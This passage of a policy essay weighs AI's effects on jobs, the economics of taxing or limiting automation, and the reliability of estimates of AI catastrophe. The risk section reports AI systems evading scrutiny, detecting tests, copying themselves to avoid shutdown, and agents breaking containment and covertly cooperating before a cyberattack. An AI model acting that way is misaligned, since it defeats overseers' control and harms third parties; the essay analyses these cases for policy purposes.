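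They can also argue that most of the evidence is out of date. The investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs, said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. If he is right, data from before 2026 offer little evidence of how capable AI affects employment. In November 2026 Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that roughly 35 council staff used to do.

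In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment as bad as in 2009–2013 but for longer. He does expect painful disruption over years and probably decades, with falling wages for some workers and sudden changes in particular occupations. He argues that people who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment fail to explain what society would do with all the extra output. If people spend their gains on other things, workers may be needed to provide them.

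Past experience supports this view. SIEPR points out that companies invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s, after firms had bought new software, retrained their staff and reorganised. Technology that does part of a job can also increase demand for the people who do the rest. Casey Mulligan, another former member of the council's staff, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped to increase demand for economists. Berger notes that the share of American workers who are software developers rose over the past year, although developers are among the workers most exposed to AI.

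The two sides disagree most about the tasks that AI does not do. Furman thinks meetings, testimony and persuasion are less exposed than analysis and writing. If people keep doing those tasks and the tasks require most of a team, AI will change jobs more than it reduces staff. If AI can eventually do them too, or three people can cover the meetings of ten, past experience is a poor guide to job loss.

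Neither side has earned much trust in its predictions of when job loss will occur. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face its highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no spike that summer. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI and urged humility because of the record of past forecasting methods. They also noted that exposed occupations are officially projected to grow more slowly through 2034, a much milder effect than their chief executive predicted.

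### What to look for by 2028

Amodei's five-year forecast ends in 2030 and Berger considers change over decades, so readers have to infer what each would expect by 2028. If half of entry-level office jobs disappeared at an even pace over five years from May 2025, about 30 percent would be gone by May 2028. The loss by then would be smaller if replacement started slowly and then accelerated.

| | Observed by late 2026 | Rapid replacement, by 2028 | Slow adjustment, by 2028 |
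|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 11 percent fewer than in November 2022 in the ADP sample | Entry-level office jobs down by something like 30 percent | Further decline in some occupations, recovery in others |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | No comparable gap | Widespread layoffs and falling employment | Different tasks, but little overall loss of jobs |
| Unemployment | Up by less than 1 point since 2022 in both the most and least exposed fifths | Much higher in exposed occupations, even without a recession | Rises and falls mainly with the business cycle |

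Employment among experienced office workers is a better test of Amodei's forecast against the forecast of slow adjustment than entry-level hiring or overall unemployment. Another drop in entry-level hiring would fit either forecast, and a recession would raise unemployment regardless of AI. If experienced office workers lose their jobs in large numbers while occupations less exposed to AI keep growing, and they still cannot find comparable work a year later, the forecast of slow adjustment will be hard to defend. If they are still employed in 2028 and AI is much more capable, Amodei's forecast will look badly wrong.

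## Whether job loss justifies restricting AI

Even if Amodei's forecast is right and AI puts millions of office workers out of a job, the standard economic advice is to help the people it harms rather than restrict the technology.

Suppose a tax preparer charges $300 for a return, and one of her clients switches to an AI tool that does it for $50. The preparer loses the $300 but earns $200 by spending the freed afternoon on bookkeeping for someone else. She is $100 worse off and the client is $250 better off, so together they gain $150.

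The preparer's loss looks like an externality because she had no part in the sale of the AI tool. A collection of policy ideas from Anthropic uses the phrase "negative externalities imposed on displaced workers". Economists distinguish pecuniary externalities, which affect people only through prices, from other harms to outsiders, such as a neighbour's illness from factory smoke. Unlike the illness, which benefits nobody, a fall in price gives the buyer what the seller loses, and economists do not treat it as a reason to intervene in a well-functioning market. If they did, the state would have to protect every shop from better competitors.

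### Winners who could pay but don't

The switch to the AI tool passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The client could give the preparer $100 and still be $150 ahead, but the test does not require him to, and he almost certainly won't.

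Defenders of the test reply that people who lose from one change gain from many others. The preparer buys cheap clothes and phone calls because machines replaced weavers and switchboard operators, so over a lifetime nearly everyone gains overall, even without compensation. This is plausible when losses are small and fall more or less at random, but much less so for a 50-year-old whose whole career has lost its value, especially if AI can also do the job she retrains for. The test also counts a dollar the same whoever holds it, so a change that took $1,000 from each of a hundred clerks and gave $110,000 to one investor would pass.

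So people who lose out because of AI and get no compensation have a fair complaint. But their complaint is about the missing compensation, and stopping the technology is an expensive way to settle it. A ban on the AI tool would save the preparer $100 and cost her client $250. Anyone who wants to restrict AI to protect jobs has to explain why compensation won't be paid, or why it would cost more than the restriction.

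### A hundred workers

The preparer filled her free afternoon, but someone who loses a full-time job may spend months looking for another. She loses the work she would have done in that time, and nobody else gains from that loss.

If a company replaces 100 workers, each paid $60,000 a year, with an AI system that costs $50,000 a year per job, it saves $1 million a year from the first day. If the workers each take nine months to find a new job at the same pay, they lose $4.5 million in total. If their pay reflects what they produce, society loses that much output, and the company's savings take four and a half years to offset it. If the company scraps the system after three years, it has gained $3 million, but society is $1.5 million poorer. And if the new jobs pay $50,000, the savings never offset the initial loss, because the workers keep losing as much each year as the company saves.

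One objection to restricting AI is that the law could require severance pay instead. If the company had to pay nine months' severance, it would replace the workers only if it expected the savings to last more than four and a half years, and no official would have to judge which uses of AI are worthwhile. However, companies facing large severance bills may hire fewer people to begin with. A weaker objection is that the workers should have offered to stay for slightly less than $50,000, which would have removed the company's reason to replace them. Workers sometimes do this, but few get the chance, and the AI system may cost $30,000 next year.

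The losses grow when many companies automate at once. Suppose ten companies like this one replace their staff in the same month, and the average job search lengthens from nine months to eighteen because a thousand people are competing for the same vacancies. Each group of workers now loses $9 million, and each company needs nine years of savings to offset that loss. If the companies automated one at a time, nine months apart, searches would stay short and the workers would lose $45 million in total instead of $90 million. The companies would give up $33.75 million in savings while they waited, leaving a net gain of about $11 million. But if the AI system saved $20,000 a job, waiting would cost $67.5 million, and it would be better to let all the companies go ahead at once. Slowing automation can therefore be worthwhile when automation saves little per job and crowds the job market, but it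 becomes harder to justify as the savings grow.

### When taxing automation can be efficient

Economists have worked out several versions of this argument properly, mostly with robots in mind.

One argument for restricting automation concerns displaced workers who cannot borrow. A laid-off clerk who expects to earn well again in three years may need some of that income now for rent, but no bank will lend it to her. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models this problem mathematically. A company deciding whether to automate weighs future profits against present costs at the market interest rate, while the clerk would give up a lot of later income for a little more today. The company ignores her need for money now, so it automates sooner than the two of them would choose together. In theory, a tax on automation combined with job programmes can make displaced workers better off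 and leave everyone else no worse off.

Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a fuller model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. In this model, automation took 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention and 22 years under the best policy. The tax started at about 5 percent, rose to 7 percent over a decade and was close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gained the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lost 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent. The overall gain was 0.20 percent. In a 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi had estimated that gain at 4 percent, so the size of the benefit should not carry much weight.

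One objection to the tax is that the government could give the clerk money instead. Beraja and Zorzi agree that a government able to do this fully would not need the tax. They estimate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 for the average affected worker would help those workers as much as the tax does. But the total bill would be orders of magnitude larger than the budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by trade. This weakens the case for relying on compensation, because it shows how little of it Congress has been willing to fund.

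Another limit matters more for AI. The clerk wants to borrow because she expects her income to recover. If AI permanently lowers demand for her work, she has no higher future income to borrow against, so this reason for slowing automation is weaker even though she is worse off.

Another argument for restricting AI concerns automation that saves very little. American taxes fall more heavily on wages than on capital, so a company may replace a worker with a machine to save tax, even when the machine is otherwise no cheaper. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) conclude in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the last tasks companies choose to automate add little to productivity but still displace people. They calculate that if Congress cannot adopt the best possible tax system, modest reforms could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent, and an extra tax on automation would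 make the economy more efficient. But the case for that extra tax depends on this condition, and the better course is to stop favouring machines in the tax code. An AI tax would also fall on uses that save a great deal, such as a system that does an analyst's week of work in an hour.

The remaining economic argument is about inequality. A government may want to help people whose wages fell because of machines, but it cannot easily tell who they are, so it can tax the machines to help them indirectly. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derived formulas for such a tax from evidence on how robots change wages at different income levels. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the formulas gave a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Werning said that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The calculated rate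 might fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would affect inequality less.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, would tax robots only while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch to other kinds of work, remain in the labour force. After those workers retire, the best robot tax is zero. The three economists also raise the main objection, that taxing robots alongside a more progressive version of the present income tax reduces inequality but with a substantial loss of efficiency, and that a redesigned income tax could reduce inequality with a smaller loss.

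These results may not apply to AI. Costinot and Werning drew on a study of robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007, many of them in factories. The occupations most exposed to AI include software development, which pays well. A tax that protects programmers from competition and makes software more expensive for everyone else could increase inequality.

### What money does not replace

Compensating people for lost wages also leaves some harms unaddressed. AI can weaken workers' bargaining power even if no one is dismissed, because an employer who could replace them has less reason to agree to a raise. Severance pay and unemployment benefits do not help people who keep their jobs on worse terms. Work also gives people a routine, colleagues and a sense of being needed. Amodei considers meaning and purpose ultimately more important than income, and would accept some economic inefficiency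 to slow job loss.

But restricting AI is a roundabout way to protect either of these. Stronger bargaining rights or a higher minimum wage would address weak bargaining power more directly. As for meaning, a job that exists only because the law forbids a cheaper method may do little to make its holder feel needed, and plenty of people would give up their present job if they could afford to. Amodei doubts that policy can supply purpose, but he thinks it can give society time to work the question out.

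### The measures on offer

Since nobody can forecast the scale of job loss, it matters what each measure would cost if the feared losses never came.

| Measure | What it does for a displaced worker | Cost if mass job loss never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff reporting | Nothing directly | Paperwork |
| Wage insurance | Tops up lower pay in a new job | Small, since few people claim |
| Retraining | Helps if there are jobs to train for | The price of the courses |
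| Support triggered by unemployment | Replaces income for longer | Close to nothing |
| Automation or compute tax | Slows replacement and can pay for support | Less use of AI, including uses that displace nobody |
| Limits on deployment | Keeps her in the job for a time | Higher prices and slower improvement in the work covered |

Reporting requirements have made the most progress. In California, an employer already had to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at a site with at least 75 employees. Under a law signed on 30 September 2026, an employer whose layoffs are substantially due to AI will also have to state how many jobs are affected, which functions AI will take over and the type of system used (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). An earlier draft was stricter, with 90 days' notice and a threshold of 25 workers, according to the law firm Ogletree. Lawmakers also dropped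 a duty to give notice when a company stops hiring for a position because of AI, and asked a state agency for a report on hiring instead. The dropped duty mattered because the best evidence of harm so far concerns young people whom companies did not hire.

Employers may not report AI-related job losses candidly. New York has asked about AI in its layoff notices since 2025, but no company has cited it, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Yet the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 for which AI was the stated reason. Companies may like to mention AI to investors but not to a labour department. Connecticut has had a similar rule for layoff notices since October. New York's legislature has also passed a bill for annual reports on hours, new jobs and posts left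 empty because of AI, though its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which went to committee that November. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. The Senate bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. It would count a vacancy only if somebody had held the post in the previous quarter, so a company would not report junior posts it never created. In a March letter, Warner (2026) and other senators proposed adding questions to official surveys,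 including some about the occupations and wages of people whom companies hire and lose. Researchers could use those answers without relying on employers' opinions of what AI caused.

Wage insurance and retraining help people directly, but the evidence for them, summarised in the economic policy framework Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026), is uneven. American research suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, though shorter courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Many of the recent bills in Congress centre on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). One of them would set up a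 federal trust fund for workers, funded by the companies that benefit most from AI (Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

Support that starts only when unemployment reaches a set level is the best answer to uncertainty about job loss, because legislators can pass it without agreeing on a forecast. Senator Ron Wyden's bill, introduced in October, would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with at most 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The rate in June was 4.2 percent (Fortune, 2026), so this part of the bill would cost nothing for now.

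Anthropic's framework extends the idea to a set of policies. At around 5 percent unemployment, it recommends wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles, and investment accounts that give people a share in AI's growth. At around 10 percent, it would expand unemployment benefits and pay for basic needs when those benefits run out. It would also support rules on how fast companies displace workers, provided that the rules apply to every company, because a company that slows down alone loses business to the others. If unemployment rises above any past peak, it suggests studying a basic income and new taxes, perhaps on computing power or on tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage.

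The unemployment rate is a crude trigger for policy because it misses people who settle for worse jobs. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages and underemployment too. The company has a financial stake in the order in which these policies take effect. The public would pay for wage insurance from the start, while taxes on AI use would begin only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic does say it is willing to pay its fair share.

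Token taxes already have supporters, according to Brookings, and they would be simpler to collect than a tax on each replaced worker. But they tax AI use rather than job loss, so a hospital that uses AI to check scans for missed tumours might pay more than an insurer that has dismissed its claims staff. Limits on deployment, such as a cap on how many staff a company may replace in a year, address job loss more directly. They would let regulators spread out layoffs, as in the example of the ten companies. They would be hard to enforce because officials would have to decide which departures AI had caused, the same judgement that makes layoff reports unreliable.

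### Limits on developing new models

A rule against building more capable models would still let employers use current models to cut staff. It also could not distinguish between uses. The next model may replace claims clerks and also help chemists find a drug. A limit on development would delay both, while a limit on deployment could apply to claims offices alone.

Job loss could justify slowing AI development if new models displaced workers faster than they could retrain. A bookkeeper might take an 18-month course to become a paralegal and find that a new model does paralegal work by the time she finishes. If that happened to many people, retraining would be wasted, and any list of protected occupations would be out of date before it took effect. Wage insurance, which tops up pay in a new job, would not help people who couldn't find one. Slowing the pace of new models would then address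 the cause of the harm and give people time to use what they had learned. Supporters of a slowdown need to show that employers adopt new models within months and that governments cannot slow adoption directly. Employment figures up to late 2026 do not show displacement on anything like that scale. This argument does not cover pauses defended on safety grounds, which need a separate justification.

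Even then, the economic research supports a delay rather than a permanent limit. Beraja and Zorzi's tax fades out once workers have had time to move, and Guerreiro and colleagues' tax ends when the affected generation retires. If AI permanently lowers the demand for human work, a delay would let people earn wages for a few more years but wouldn't restore that demand. Everyone would wait longer for what the new models could do, and governments would still have to decide how people without work will share in the income that AI produces.

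## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The other main reason to limit AI development is the fear of a catastrophe. Informed people put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity anywhere from well under 1 percent to more than 10 percent, and we have no tested method for determining who is right. We have better evidence about particular steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether AI agents break out of the systems that contain them.

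### Routes to catastrophe

Someone could use AI to kill people on purpose. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, few want to use one, and hardly anyone is in both groups. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky that a capable enough model could give people with the motive the skills they lack. A model could also help someone attack computer systems. Cyberattacks kill mostly indirectly, for example by cutting off power to hospitals, so an attack would have to do lasting damage to cause mass death.

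People could also lose control of an AI system that nobody designed as a weapon. An agent can't finish a long task if someone switches it off, so an agent that plans well may copy itself to another computer or hide what it is doing, whatever the task is. If it also controls enough money, machines or other agents, people may be unable to stop it.

A cascading failure can happen even if nobody misuses AI and every system follows its instructions. If power companies, hospitals and banks all depend on the same few models, one fault could stop them all at once, and they may no longer employ anyone who can do the work by hand. Carpenter and colleagues list disruption of transport and power generation among the possible catastrophes, along with military escalation. Engineers could repair most such failures before they killed millions, so the concern is a long failure across a large area.

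### Arguments, tests and incidents

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) describes the theoretical case for expecting human extinction as a chain of three steps: developers build AI that is more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, and it displaces us. He finds precedents for each step. AI already beats people at chess and Go, existing systems do things their developers did not want, and since humans came to dominate the Earth, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. These precedents make each step believable, but they do not show that one leads to the next. Tokson also compares AI to invasive species, but AI systems still need people to run the power stations, whereas invasive species did not depend in this way on the animals they displaced.

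In tests, some AI systems have worked against their developers' wishes. Tokson mentions one that was trained to sort data quickly but deleted it instead, and another that learned to appear inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. Newer agents can do much more. A June progress report by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes agents completing programming tasks that would take people weeks. METR grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how deceptive it was.

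Test results can make a model look better or worse behaved than it is. A researcher may create a situation so artificial that the bad behaviour would never occur in ordinary use, or a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. It also noted that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Several developers, it added, had put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon.

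Evidence on biological weapons has become more worrying. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which researchers posed as attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to them. That study is too old to be reassuring about current models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for weapons. But this is a company's brief description of its own trials, and Amodei gave it while defending the company's record.

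The break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 had real victims. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before they attacked Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that they needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

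People can still disagree about what caused the incidents. According to Mowshowitz, critics of Anthropic point to a letter in which it told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of bad goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. If misconfiguration was the whole cause, more careful engineering would fix the problem. If the agents would have broken out of any environment with a weakness, the problem will get harder as agents become better at finding weaknesses. Either way, the incidents show that containment can fail, but not that people would be unable to stop the agents afterwards.

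### Low risk, for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's own models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Three METR researchers reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

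That kind of reassurance does not last as models improve. Anthropic itself lists several ways its assessment could be wrong: models may have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was dangerously speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but legislators can check only part of the reasoning behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of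 the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

### The estimates

None of this evidence yields a probability by itself, so people who want one ask experts or forecasters. The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from a loss of control over AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Tokson writes that a majority of experts gave at least 10 percent, but the share was between 38 and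 51 percent, depending on the question's wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a more demanding method in late 2022. It ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. Few changed their minds (Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). The institute has since questioned a panel of experts and begun to collect forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives both sets of figures and defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population.

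| Who answered | When | Outcome caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | Catastrophe by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |

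The tournament's two groups answered the same question, but their medians differed by a factor of eight. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter gave 12 percent or more. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models' training data probably included many of the human estimates, so their forecasts are not an independent check on those estimates.

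Some people inside the AI companies give much higher figures. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. The institute attributes to Amodei an estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction within a few decades. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That same week, the AI models' estimate was a 0.01 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within twelve months. Christiano and the models could both be right, since people might lose control of AI long before anyone died.

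Definitions also explain some of the other differences. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports a study whose respondents gave a 20 percent chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths. The expert panel's 0.3 percent by 2030 was for a much larger event, one that kills roughly 800 million people. Some surveys do not measure probability. In a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development, which someone could support whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or 50 percent.

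### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Human extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate its probability, as a car insurer does with accident records. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably produce a very low figure, but only for today's technology.

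A good theory can help researchers estimate how likely an event is even if nobody has observed one like it. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but they can estimate how often one that large will happen because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. But extinction by AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested model of either.

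Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, because predicting elections well does not show skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers lose very little under ordinary scoring rules. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even when the true chance is one in a million. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores that the first is better. The two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred, and even then the difference in their scores is small compared with the luck in each score.

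That calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, all about events with a true chance below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Somebody could run such a test, but it would have to use events like bank failures or floods, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The standard scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of their range. There are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's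 freedom. Harford complains that one might as well "just make up a number" for P(doom), the popular name for these estimates.

### Replies

One reply to the claim that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe is that policy implies a probability anyway. A government that does nothing about AI acts as if the danger were too small to justify the burden of a rule, even if no official has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

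They could answer that the state must justify restricting people but not leaving them alone. In their view, it should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He is right that governments can be justified in acting without them. But this does not make the experts' estimates more reliable, and some rules for choosing a policy do not require probabilities.

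Another reply is to use a range. Tokson suggests estimating each step towards extinction separately and multiplying the results. Someone who puts the three steps at 50, 20 and 10 percent gets a 1 percent chance of extinction, while someone who puts them at 90, 60 and 50 percent gets 27 percent. None of these estimates is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of 27. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, therefore treats a single figure as misleading. He calculated a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. A range is an honest way to convey the uncertainty, but it may be so wide that it includes the estimates of people on both sides of a debate about regulation.

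The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that evidence has accumulated since they wrote in 2024, when nobody could yet point to an AI company's agents that had broken out and attacked another business. Forecasters also have more of a track record, at least on AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a more suitable subject for forecasts than catastrophe. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusts estimates of catastrophic risk at all to prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts. Todd's results weaken that advice, but someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong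 about whether it will kill people.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. How quickly their skill declines on unusual questions is still unknown, and few questions are as unusual as whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Writing the disaster before estimating it

Even the best forecaster cannot give a probability for an event that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues consider this the central weakness of current risk analysis. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

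Their remedy is "dark speculation", which they model on an American programme for terrorism insurance. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time and wind direction. No such attack has happened, but the details gave insurers something definite to work on. For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and write the next story.

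The mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss over a given period is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version of the model, the expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from one. A catastrophe that happens once in 200 years on average and does $400 billion of damage has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Analysts can add up these figures for different kinds of catastrophe, as long as they do not count the same event twice.

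Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the people who write the stories should be independent of the people who estimate the probabilities. This is sensible, since anyone who has spent weeks on a story is likely to find it plausible. They also want the stories to include what could have prevented the disaster, which would help a regulator even if the probability estimate were badly wrong.

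Underwriters following this procedure would also be guessing, because they have no more records of AI catastrophes than anyone else. Vivid details can make a story seem more likely, even though each one makes it less likely that events will match the story exactly. The total also leaves out disasters nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this uncertainty, but they expect it to restrain overreaction as well as complacency, because anyone who fears a disaster would have to explain how it would happen.

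### What the numbers can support

The estimates are good enough to reject the claim that the danger is negligible. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 260, and most people would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million needs strong evidence, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the state of the evidence, nobody has any. Their argument therefore counts against confident claims that the risk is tiny as much as against confident predictions of catastrophe.

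The estimates can also help governments rank dangers. The expert panel gave a 4.2 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and a 2 percent chance of one caused by AI, so AI accounts for roughly half of the danger these experts see. For the AI models, the figures were 8.5 and 6 percent. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports that scientists named malicious use of AI alongside nuclear war. Rankings are more reliable than the numbers, because someone who exaggerates every danger equally still ranks them correctly. But they become unreliable if people exaggerate the danger from AI in particular, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. Governments can reasonably plan for AI catastrophes as seriously as for nuclear war or pandemics, but the figures are not precise enough to justify giving AI exactly twice the budget of another danger.

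The estimates are of little use for settling the details of a rule. Suppose legislators have to decide whether mandatory testing should cover ten companies or twenty. Even if they agreed on what it is worth to avoid a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, they would need to know how much the wider rule lowers the chance of catastrophe. It might lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, while the expert panel's and the AI models' estimates for 2050 differ by four points. Alexander says AI forecasters have yet to master questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?", and the Forecasting Research Institute describes its own forecasts for different policies as preliminary.

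It is also unclear what policies experts assume when they estimate the risk. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent may expect governments to require testing and companies to hold back dangerous models. If so, the chance without those measures is higher than 2 percent, and an opponent of regulation cannot cite the low figure as a reason to do without them.

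## Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risk

Legislators can calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worth its cost, even without a reliable estimate of that risk. Cost-benefit analysis does this by comparing expected gains and losses in one unit, usually money. For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, the required reduction is often surprisingly small, but showing that a particular rule would achieve it is harder than calculating it.

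### The price of a small risk

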